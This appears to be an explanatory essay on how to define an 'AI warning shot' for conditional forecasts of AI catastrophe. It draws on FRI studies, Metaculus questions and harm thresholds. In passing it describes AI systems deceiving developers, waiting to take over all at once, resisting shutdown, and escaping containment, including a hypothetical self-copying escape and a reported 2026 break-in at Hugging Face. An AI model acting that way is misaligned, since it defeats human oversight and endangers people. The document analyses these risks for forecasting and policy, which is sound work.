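# How to define an AI warning shot for use in conditional forecasts of catastrophe

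## What is an AI warning shot, and what does it mean to condition a forecast on one?

An AI warning shot is a serious failure of an AI system that falls short of catastrophe and could alert people to a greater danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the phrase's entry into the AI safety literature to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. Writers who use it are often thinking of nuclear power. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed how Americans saw the risks of nuclear energy. AI might have a similar accident, early enough for people to act on it.

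Forecasters want to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction before 2100, and how that probability would change if a warning shot came first. Conditioning a forecast on a warning shot means assuming that the event has happened, then estimating the chance of the catastrophe. This works only if everyone assumes the same event, but people who write about AI risk use "warning shot" for anything from a fault caught in a laboratory to a global disaster.

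### What people mean by the term

AISafety.info describes a broad use of "warning shot" that covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. The narrow use also requires the event to have disastrous consequences, such as mass death. The broad use can cover many kinds of events. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists candidates including mass unemployment, a stock market crash and a wave of whistleblowing by researchers at AI companies.

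The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the term more specifically in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If AI systems are prone to seek power in unintended ways, he expects developers to see this first in comparatively weak systems and correct it there, and he counts those episodes as warning shots. His examples are early AI agents that lie to humans, break out of contained environments or get access to resources without authorisation. The episodes don't have to hurt anyone. They matter to him as evidence about how well the training methods work.

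In the post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that advanced AI systems will closely resemble one another, so if one is deceptive, the others probably will be too. He thought a warning shot for deception was unlikely in that case, because the deceptive systems could wait and all turn on people at once. Commenters objected, and after several rounds the participants noticed that they partly disagreed about what "warning shot" meant. One counted a deceptive model found during training, and even an old demonstration in which a boat-racing program misbehaved because its reward was wrong. Another required a death or a loss in the millions of dollars, because a warning shot was supposed to alarm people whom the existing evidence had not. Hubinger defined a warning shot as a situation in which a deployed model "causes obvious, real-world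 harm" through the problem in question, which excludes deception found in a lab test.

A commenter in the thread also distinguished "strong" warning shots, in which an AI system tries to take over the world and fails, from "weak" ones, which include anything less. The commenter doubted that a strong one would ever happen. If AI systems become good at deception, and at judging whether a takeover would work, before they are able to carry one out, they will probably wait until they can succeed on the first attempt, much as mutinous sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to take the ship.

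Another participant estimated the probability of four increasingly severe events, assuming no sudden jump in capabilities and a problem still unsolved by the time AI systems could do each level of damage. The estimates were 95% for an event with some actual damage, mostly to trust, 90% for something comparable to a crime, 60% for a major event with lots of damage and huge news coverage, and 20% for a failed takeover. The same person's probability of "a warning shot" could therefore be 95% or 20%, depending on how the term is defined.

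*Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three terms. A warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. A warning sign is any event that raises such concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe; an unusually persuasive book could be one. A fire alarm is a warning sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, meaning that everyone sees the danger and knows that the others see it too. Some writers say "warning shot" or "fire alarm" when they mean a warning sign.

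Even Three Mile Island, the standard example, fails the EA Forum's stricter test for a warning shot. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' catalogue of cases from other technologies, rates the harm from the accident as too small to measure. Chernobyl comes closer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, treats a warning shot as a limited disaster short of extinction and uses Chernobyl as the comparison.

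The essayist Gwern Branwen reverses the requirement in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, by definition. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls that a warning shot.

Applying these senses to a single hypothetical case shows how much they differ. A developer is testing a model in a sealed environment. The model finds a way out and starts copying itself to an outside server. Monitoring software raises an alert, engineers cut the connection, and nobody is harmed.

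| Sense of "warning shot" | Does the caught escape count? |
|---|---|
| Broad use in AISafety.info | Yes, if it inspires concern |
| Narrow use in AISafety.info | No, because there was no disaster |
| Carlsmith | Yes: unintended power-seeking, seen and corrected |
| Hubinger | No: the model was not deployed and did no real-world harm |
| "Strong" sense in the thread under his post | Only if the escape was part of an attempt to take over the world |
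| EA Forum | No, though it may be a warning sign |
| Branwen | Yes, if anything does |

A forecaster using Branwen's definition of a warning shot and one using the EA Forum's could agree on every fact of this case and still disagree about whether it qualifies, each citing the fact that nobody was harmed.

### What the conditional forecast says

Write U for the target outcome, the catastrophe whose probability is wanted, and C for the condition, here that a warning shot happens by a stated date. Not-C means that the date passes without one. P(U) is the forecaster's overall probability of the catastrophe. P(U | C), the conditional probability, is its probability in those futures where the warning shot happens, and P(U | not-C) is its probability in the rest. One identity ties them together:

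P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not-C) × P(U | not-C)

For example, a forecaster might consider 1,000 equally likely futures. In 400 of them a warning shot happens by the date, and 32 of those 400 end in the catastrophe. Of the 600 futures without a warning shot, 18 end in the catastrophe. Then P(C) is 40%, P(U | C) is 32 out of 400, or 8%, and P(U | not-C) is 18 out of 600, or 3%. The catastrophe occurs in 50 of the 1,000 futures, so P(U) is 5%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.05.

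Forecasters can also use the identity to check that their answers are consistent. P(U) always lies between the two conditional probabilities because it is their weighted average. If this forecaster kept P(U) at 5% and P(C) at 40% but gave P(U | C) as 15%, then out of 1,000 futures, 60 would have both a warning shot and a catastrophe. But a P(U) of 5% allows only 50 catastrophes in total, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

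A conditional probability measures how likely an outcome is among the futures that meet a condition, not whether the condition causes the outcome. The gap between 8% and 3% may exist only because warning shots are more common in futures where AI is hard to control, even if they don't make the catastrophe more likely. Carlsmith reads warning shots this way when he calls early misbehaviour important evidence of a wider problem. P(U | C) can also be the lower figure, as it would be for someone who shares the view of the participant who gave the series of percentages under Hubinger's post and thought an existential catastrophe more likely if no warning shots come. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot by itself changes little, because the competitors' incentives stay the same.

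Not-C needs as much thought as C. It includes futures where AI progress stalls, futures where developers solve the problem quietly, and futures where the catastrophe comes without warning. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book on AI and extinction, suggests that a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence would be of this last kind. It argues that any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much dumber system.

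### Why anyone asks experts for such numbers

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of probability judgments from people who know a subject. Decision-makers use it when they lack good data and tested models. This is the case for AI takeover, since there is no record of past takeovers from which to compute a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that expert opinion varies greatly on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

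Accuracy scores can show which forecasters are right on most subjects, but they don't work well for existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They propose supplementing the usual accuracy scores with a test of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments.

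Conditional forecasts help with the same difficulty, because people may live to see and discuss a warning shot, unlike extinction in 2100. Suppose one expert puts extinction at 1% and another at 20%. If a warning shot by 2030 would move the first expert to 10%, they have found an event worth watching. If it would move neither, waiting for the event won't settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote questions of this kind in 2022 and 2023.

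Defining warning shots is also useful for policy. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* would like agreements negotiated in advance that name an event as the tipping point for action. California's Senate Bill 53 already includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may struggle to recognise early warning shots, and may raise false alarms over lesser events until nobody takes the threat seriously.

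### Making the condition checkable

Operationalisation means rewriting a loose idea as a question with a checkable answer. The written rules for judging the answer yes or no are the question's resolution criteria, and the person, panel or source that applies them is the resolver. This is easy for subjects with a regular data source, such as tomorrow's rainfall or a share price. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier attempts to produce forecasting questions automatically relied on such sources, which limited the variety of questions. The paper uses language models to write and resolve a wider range. AI warning shots have no regular data source, so somebody has to write the rules for identifying them.

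The standard check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test. It comes from decision analysis, a discipline for making choices under uncertainty that Ronald Howard named in 1964. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but has no opinion about what your words mean, could answer it without asking you anything. *The Clarity Test*, a tribute to Howard by the consultancy SDG, uses the test's other common name.

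In the case of the caught escape, the clairvoyant knows what the model did, what it would have done next, how every official reacted and that nobody died. She can say whether the model sent data to an outside server before a given date. But even with all this information, she can't say whether there was a warning shot until she is told which sense of the term is meant.

Passing the clairvoyance test is necessary, but the person who eventually resolves the question won't be clairvoyant. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. A clairvoyant would know how it began, but investigators might not. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and an AI company whose model had helped might have kept no record of the conversation, or might prefer to hide it.

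A definition that a forecaster can use therefore has to specify the size of the harm, which in the senses above runs from none at all to a global catastrophe. It also has to specify the role of AI. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that if a terrorist uses an AI system to make a bioweapon, AI companies may reply that the danger was always the wrong people having AI. If the definition refers only to an "AI disaster", forecasters have to guess whether such a case counts. The definition also has to state how capable the system must be. Carlsmith, for instance, doesn't think that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, giving false information qualifies as a warning shot for the kinds of power-seeking that worry him most. Finally, the definition needs a deadline, because without one a warning shot could always still happen, so not-C could never come true.

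It also needs a resolver to decide whether an event counts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book mentioned above, said people had to take this as a warning shot. Other experts in the same story attributed the hack to trial and error and saw no cause for panic.

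## Why does vague wording make experts answer different questions?

Experts arguing about the break-in at Hugging Face are discussing the same event, but forecasters answering a conditional question in advance have only a description, and very different events may fit it. "A serious AI failure by 2030" could be a software fault that brings down a power grid, a terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot, or an AI system that keeps running after its developer tries to switch it off. A forecaster has to give one probability of catastrophe covering all of these, and it depends heavily on which of them she expects.

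### The mix of cases

The forecaster with 1,000 equally likely futures found a warning shot in 400 of them and a catastrophe in 32 of those 400, so P(U | C) was 8%. Suppose she now sorts the 400 futures by the kind of warning shot. In 280 it is an ordinary AI accident, in 100 it is misuse (a person deliberately uses AI to do harm), and in 20 an AI system resists human control. She expects the catastrophe to follow in 14 of the accident futures, 10 of the misuse futures and 8 of the futures where a system resists control, which still adds up to 32.

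To write this in symbols, divide the events that would satisfy C into kinds, so that each event belongs to exactly one kind. The probability that C happens and the catastrophe follows is then the sum, over the kinds, of P(U | kind) × P(kind). Dividing by P(C) turns each P(kind) into P(kind | C), which is the share of the C futures that contain that kind of event:

P(U | C) = sum over kinds of P(U | kind) × P(kind | C)

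These shares are the forecaster's mix of cases, and they add up to 100%. An event that fits two kinds, such as a terrorist using an AI tool that also resists shutdown, needs a rule that assigns it to one of them. Otherwise it would be counted twice.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, agree that the chance of the catastrophe is 5% after an ordinary accident, 10% after misuse and 40% after a system resists control. They differ only in how likely they think a warning shot is to be of each kind.

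| Kind of event | Chance of catastrophe after it | Ana's weight | Adds to Ana's answer | Ben's weight | Adds to Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Misuse | 10% | 25% | 2.5 points | 20% | 2 points |
| System resists control | 40% | 5% | 2 points | 70% | 28 points |
| All kinds | | 100% | **8%** | 100% | **30.5%** |

Ana and Ben would give the same probability of catastrophe after any one of these events. But someone who saw only their two answers would conclude that Ben finds warning shots far more alarming than Ana does.

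If Ana and Ben both think that some kind of warning shot has a 40% chance of happening by the deadline, then Ana puts the overall chance that a system resists control by then at 2%, and Ben puts it at 28%. This is a real disagreement about AI, and it may be their most important one. But it is about what will happen before the deadline, which the conditional question was supposed to set aside by having them both assume the event.

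Suppose the question's author narrows C so that only the resisting system counts. Ana and Ben now both answer 40%, and the gap of 22.5 points disappears. They now disagree about P(C) instead, at 2% against 28%, which is better because everyone will know by the deadline whether C happened. The narrower definition has two drawbacks: Ana has to imagine a future that she considers very unlikely, and accidents and misuse now fall under not-C. With her 5% overall probability of catastrophe, not-C covers 980 of her 1,000 futures, 42 of them catastrophic, which raises her P(U | not-C) from 3% to 4.3%.

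Narrowing the wording doesn't remove all the spread, because "a system resists control" still covers different events. A program might delay its own shutdown for a few minutes in a test, or keep itself running for weeks while its developer and the police try to stop it. Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance after the short delay and a 60% chance after the long struggle. An even split between them gives the 40% that Ana and Ben had in mind. A third expert who accepts both figures but expects nine in ten cases to be short delays will answer 24%. The question's author could narrow the wording again, but each narrowing makes the event rarer, and nobody expects to see a very specific event. Some of the remaining spread also reflects disagreement that the question is meant to measure, since two people who picture exactly the same event can still disagree about what it would lead to.

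### What FRI's forecasters had in mind

FRI ran into this problem in April and May 2023, when it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (generalists with exceptionally accurate forecasting records), and eleven were "concerned" participants who knew the field of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes how the two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

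A vaguely worded question can lead participants to imagine different events, a limitation that the study lists and that Alex Lawsen pointed out when commenting on the report. If participants are asked, "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who expects AI to be dangerous will think of a range of events that includes a system holding out against powerful governments. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely will assume that nearly every "yes" would come from an innocuous event that met the criteria only on a technicality. Given a "yes", the first person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe may rise sharply while the second person's hardly changes, even if they would react identically to the same actual event.

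A forecaster's general view of AI risk helps set the weights in the formula. Ana and Ben's mixes could have differed by chance, but Lawsen's example suggests that the most worried people will also tend to assume the worst kind of event. More and less worried forecasters would then differ in their conditional answers much as they did in their unconditional ones, and they would seem to disagree about how to read the evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think better operationalisation may reduce the problem but won't eliminate it.

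It is impossible to tell from the numbers how much of the measured disagreement came from participants giving different weights to the ways each event could happen. They gave their probability of each event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened, but not those weights. Their written explanations are more revealing, especially on a question about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The question asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

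Kim, one of the skeptics (all names are aliases), imagined an AI that spreads secretly, like a virus, towards some hidden goal. Kim put the probability of catastrophe at 0.02%, rising to 5% if the answer to the METR question was yes, assuming it happened "for real". Kim added that a great deal depended on whether the result was real or the AI had only passed some researchers' toy threshold. Gus, another skeptic, would also have gone to 5%, from 0.5%, and was also imagining a "strong" version of the result, in which AI systems were becoming autonomous and hard to control.

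James, also a skeptic, imagined a much weaker scenario, in which the models might have the three capabilities "only barely". The question required the models to be able to do these things in the wild, but not to actually be at large, harm anyone or be able to improve themselves. James also expected that a yes answer would make people work harder on safety, and was the only skeptic to say that the capabilities probably weren't a path to disaster.

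Ume, from the concerned group, moved in the opposite direction to Kim and Gus, dropping from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a model powerful enough to pass such a test would either be aligned, with goals compatible with human interests, or misaligned and foolish enough to show its abilities before it could win. Ume gave a yes a 6% chance, mostly to cover the case of an aligned model that demonstrated its abilities without causing real danger.

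The formula implies that Ume's mix must have contained few cases with a misaligned model. If Ume believed, for instance, that half of the misaligned-model cases would end in catastrophe, they could make up no more than 6% of the mix, because half of 6% is already the whole 3%.

A question that covers a mix of cases can hide a disagreement as easily as create one. Kim, a skeptic, started from 0.02%, and Ume, a worried expert, started from 60%. Conditional on the same question, they gave similar figures of 5% and 3%, but Kim's was for a hidden AI virus and Ume's was mostly for a cooperative machine. Their near-agreement is therefore little evidence of whether they would react alike to any real result from METR.

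Counting mild cases raises P(C), the chance of a yes, and also makes a yes less alarming. Skeptics who thought a yes fairly likely tended to explain that the criteria could be met without any misalignment. One skeptic, Blake, gave the METR question a 15% chance of a yes, and would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.22% after a yes and 0.196% after a no. Kim gave the same question a 0.1% chance of a yes. We would expect these forecasts if Blake counted many harmless results and Kim very few, though Blake may instead have found the dangerous results less worrying.

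### Ambiguity and breadth

A question can produce these results if it is ambiguous or broad. An ambiguous question has unclear criteria, so people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the event counts. With a broad question, everyone can agree on what counts, but the events that count are unlike one another.

FRI's participants faced a clearly ambiguous question about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will develop some of the same subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost anything. The question asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples by 2030 of AI models in different domains "demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals". Wesley, a concerned participant, wanted to know who would judge what counted as a demonstration. Wesley's probabilities depended so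 much on the answer that the forecast was "essentially meaningless", even by the standards of one made in about ten minutes. Ume thought such subgoals were not very difficult to demonstrate and wouldn't have updated much. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found them.

The concerned group's median probability of a yes to this question was 65% and the skeptics' was 14%, but a yes would have given them almost no information about the risk of the catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk was 21% whether the answer was yes or no. Both groups had named instrumental convergence as important to their views on AI risk, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the question's wording may have been the problem. Related questions, including the one about METR, were relatively informative.

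Even the METR question was ambiguous, although it came with a page of resolution criteria. The criteria required models to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment, but let whichever project did the testing decide what counted as success. Wesley noted that the forecast "varies massively" with what exactly would count as resisting shutdown. A later reader of the report was unsure whether a model could simply rent servers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secured, private computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers.

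Vague wording can make two forecasters give different answers even if, unlike Ana and Ben, they agree about what happens in each of the 1,000 futures. Suppose the question refers to a "serious AI failure" without defining it. One forecaster thinks accidents and misuse count, finds a warning shot in 400 futures, and puts the probability of catastrophe given a warning shot at 8%. The other thinks the phrase covers only systems that resist control, finds a warning shot in 20 futures, and answers 40%. Their probabilities for the warning shot itself also differ, at 40% and 2%. A one-sentence definition in the resolution criteria would make all their numbers match.

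The clairvoyance test catches this fault, because the clairvoyant has to ask which reading is meant, but it doesn't catch breadth. Another of FRI's questions asked whether "transformative economic growth" would occur by 2070, and its criteria are clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer without asking anything. Inflation-adjusted world output, as measured by the World Bank, must in some year exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. The rules even cover what happens to the count if humans go extinct.

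Yet of the 22 participants, ten thought a catastrophe would be more likely if such growth happened, eight thought it would be less likely, and four wouldn't have changed their estimate. Stella, a concerned participant, imagined a world in which people had found a way to control very powerful AI systems. Xander, from the same group, was reassured that humanity would have lived through a year with such systems. Hank, a skeptic, thought that a world sharing AI's new technologies might be more vulnerable to disruption. The same growth figure would resolve the question in all these worlds.

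Different mixes of scenarios may not explain the whole split, since some participants may have pictured the same boom and drawn opposite conclusions from it. Clear criteria don't show which explanation is right, but they make P(C) meaningful. Two people who give different probabilities of 15% growth are forecasting the same thing, and one of them will turn out to be closer. To interpret differences in P(U | C), the question writer also has to split a broad condition into narrower ones or ask forecasters how much weight they gave each scenario.

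### When the kind of event changes the direction

A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the probability of catastrophe, and it may also frighten people into acting, which should lower it. FRI's prompt didn't say whether to count both effects, but Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took into account what the event would reveal about the world. A new AI law might then worry forecasters even if it reduces risk, because governments may only pass such a law once AI has become frightening.

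The balance between the two effects depends on the kind of warning shot. For *Conditional Trees*, a separate FRI project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. The target outcome was a fall in the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. One question concerned an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030. It would resolve yes if AI systems in some country did any of five things on a large enough scale: freeze people's assets, keep citizens from voting, restrict their movement, limit their internet access, or legally bar them from certain housing or jobs.

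On average, the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. That average needs careful interpretation because only four to six experts answered each question, and they answered different sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues therefore couldn't simply average the experts' conditional probabilities. Instead, they calculated the factor by which each expert's estimate of the risk would change, averaged those factors, and multiplied the result by 17%, the whole expert group's average probability of extinction.

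One person can have a large effect on a calculation like this. Suppose that four out of five experts wouldn't change their estimates, and the fifth would go from 1% to 10%. The fifth expert's factor is 10, so the average of the five is 2.8, and the published P(U | C) would be almost 48% even if nobody in the group believed that number. The average may also show an increase when some of the experts think that the event would make the world safer.

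FRI got the opposite result when it asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two disasters, the second with more deaths or economic damage than the first. The concerned group that answered this question included many of the same experts. After they had worked on it for about an hour, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was lower if the disasters happened than if they didn't, although individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

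FRI's researchers suggested possible reasons for the difference. The concerned participants mostly expected mass deaths to make leaders and the public take AI risk seriously. The experts may not have expected frozen bank accounts or blocked votes to provoke the same reaction, or they may have thought a country would find it especially hard to recover after AI systems took over functions like these. The researchers also warned that only a handful of people answered, so the result could depend on who they happened to be.

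The two questions also differ in the outcome they forecast. One project asked about a population below 5,000, and the other also counted a permanent collapse with more survivors. The comparison therefore can't establish that lost rights raise the risk while mass deaths lower it. But it gives a forecaster good reason to ask which event "a warning shot" means before deciding whether it should move the estimate up or down.

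The administrative question is also broad, despite its precise thresholds. A bank's faulty fraud detector might freeze the accounts of millions of people, and an authoritarian government might use AI to keep a minority from voting. An AI system might also do either of these things to gain power for itself. If all three count, one expert may picture the faulty fraud detector and expect a scandal, some compensation and better software, while another may picture the system seeking power and think the catastrophe has already begun.

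## How much harm must the event do?

A question writer can exclude trivial faults by setting a minimum for the harm. Most writers set one threshold for deaths and another for money, and count any event that reaches either. These thresholds are easier to check than a word like "serious", but they determine which disasters a forecaster has to imagine. If the threshold is 100 deaths, she may think of a plane crash, but if it is 10,000, she has to think of a war or an epidemic. If the money threshold is low enough, she can ignore deaths and think about computer outages.

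### The thresholds in use

One of the lowest pairs of thresholds comes from a 2021 LessWrong post, *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, which drafted a forecasting question about events that might alert the public to AI risk. The question was whether an event "precipitated by AI" would cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in economic damage by 2032. One reply mentioned MCAS, the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Ordinary software had therefore already caused enough deaths to pass the threshold, and whether the crashes satisfied the question depended on what counted as AI.

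The forecasting site Metaculus later adopted the draft with narrower wording as *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The community forecast was 75% when 135 people had answered. By about October 2025, it was 80% with 141 people, according to the list of related questions under dschwarz and will_aldred's Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…* (2023). A related question has the same wording but requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Its forecast rose from 25% to 40% over roughly the same period, with about 40 people answering.

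FRI's thresholds vary widely, even within *Conditional Trees*. ZD30, a question about deceptive AI, can resolve yes after a system does as little as $10,000 of damage while hiding its plans. PV50's threshold is at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion, nearly the same as the LessWrong draft's. FRI's researchers often had to choose numbers for an event that an expert had described only in words. One expert imagined deceptive AI systems causing "nontrivially costly problems", which became 200 deaths or $2 billion by 2040 in JL50. Another imagined companies whose AI systems do as much damage as a major oil spill, which became 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in HS40. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 killed 11 workers and cost BP more than $60 billion, so a disaster just like it would meet HS40's financial threshold but not its death threshold.

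FRI's highest thresholds for a warning shot come from the 2023 project that brought skeptics and concerned experts together. Rosenberg and colleagues used a question called "Warning shot", with thresholds of 10,000 deaths or $10 billion by 2030. They also asked about "escalating warning shots", the two-disaster question on which the concerned group's median fell. The first disaster must kill 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second must come within three years and reach ten times those figures.

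Two American laws use similar pairs of thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments then rewrote the act to follow California's law, including its numbers, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. Both laws define the risks developers must plan for and count only certain kinds of conduct, so an incident could pass the numerical threshold and still fall outside them.

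Two surveys published in 2026 use larger sums of money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to judge which risks could be catastrophic, for example by causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

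| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI panel, 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | 50, or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| JL50 | 200 | $2 billion | $10 million |
| HS40 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
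| "Warning shot" | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Escalating, first disaster | 10,000 | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Escalating, second disaster | 100,000 | $10 billion | $100,000 |
| MIT | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

### Dollars per death

The last column divides the money threshold by the death threshold to show how much damage counts the same as one death under each definition, even if that equivalence was unintended. The figure ranges from $100,000 to $10 million in FRI's 2022 and 2023 questions, and its 2026 survey implies $2 billion.

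For comparison, the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million as the value of a statistical life for 2023 when weighing the costs of safety rules. This is what 100,000 people would pay in total to prevent one expected death if each paid $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. JL50, HS40 and the smaller Metaculus question imply values fairly close to this. The implied value of a death is about a thirteenth of the official figure in "Warning shot" and less than a hundredth in the escalating question.

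A question writer doesn't have to match the official value, because it measures what people will pay for safety, while a warning shot is supposed to alarm them. A hundred deaths may well alarm people more than a billion-dollar repair bill. That would be a reason to set the ratio above $13 million, but a ratio of $100,000 is harder to justify.

The ratio also determines which threshold an event is likely to reach first. An event that does more damage per death than the question's ratio is closer to the money threshold, and one that does less is closer to the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina killed about 1,400 people in 2005 and did about $125 billion of damage, or roughly $90 million per death. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 228,000 people and did about $10 billion of damage, or roughly $44,000 per death. With a ratio of $100,000 per death, the death threshold matters only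 for disasters like the tsunami, which kill vast numbers of people who own little. An AI disaster in a rich country would almost certainly reach the money threshold first.

In a footnote to their report, Rosenberg and colleagues paraphrase the escalating question as being about AIs that "kill large and increasing numbers of people". But two computer outages could satisfy the question's criteria without killing anyone, if the first cost $1 billion and the second $10 billion. A forecaster who remembered the paraphrase would have had very different events in mind from one who read the criteria closely.

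FRI's 2026 question has the opposite problem. Fifty deaths is the toll of a bad bus crash, while $100 billion is most of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so events will usually qualify through deaths. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Metaculus forecast of 80% before 2032 is five times as high, even though that question requires twice as many deaths and a malfunction. Its money threshold is a hundred times lower, which probably explains much of the gap. The comparison is rough, since different people answered the two questions and multiplying medians isn't strictly valid.

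The LessWrong post *Probability of AI caused disaster* includes two forecasts from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions. Manifold's users thought a catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 was more likely than a disaster with 100,000 deaths before 2029. The post's main explanation is that the first question accepts economic damage in place of deaths and also counts misuse.

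The same post found that users had given inconsistent probabilities. They put the chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of its killing at least 1,000 at 55%, which is impossible because any event that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Few people had bet on either question, but asking about several thresholds at once makes such mistakes easy to catch. It also shows how much the probability depends on the threshold. In *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a Manifold question from a set named after the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, users bet on six ranges of harm, with 1,000 deaths treated as equivalent to $1 billion in damage. The bets implied a chance of about 15% that the harm would reach that level and about 10% that it would reach 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, the thresholds in FRI's "Warning shot".

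Any definition with separate thresholds for deaths and damage can miss an event that comes close to both. An accident that kills 60 people and does $600 million of damage doesn't meet a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* uses the same numbers but avoids this problem by counting each death as $10 million and adding the damage. The accident would then count, with a total of $1.2 billion. Another advantage of adding is that the author must state the dollar value of a death openly.

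### Reaching a billion dollars

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made the program look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines, hospitals and banks had already lost their systems, and staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm that models outages, estimated the direct loss at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

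The outage was caused by a programming mistake, not an AI failure. But if an AI coding tool had written the faulty file, the outage would, on Parametrix's estimate, have exceeded the damage thresholds of the smaller Metaculus question, JL50 and the first escalating disaster. A forecaster who gives one of these questions a high probability may therefore be expecting a costly outage like this one, which would give her little reason to change her view of extinction.

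The outage also shows that a time limit on damage can be ambiguous. Both of FRI's 2023 questions require the damage to occur within a three-day period, but Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights on the fifth day. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike disputed its responsibility for them. The criteria don't specify whether damage belongs to the day the system fails or the day somebody loses money. That could decide the answer for an outage with a total cost near the threshold.

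A three-day window excludes slow harm even when the total is large. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Spread evenly over the year, that is about $170 million every three days, so the losses would not have reached $1 billion in any window even if AI had been behind every crime.

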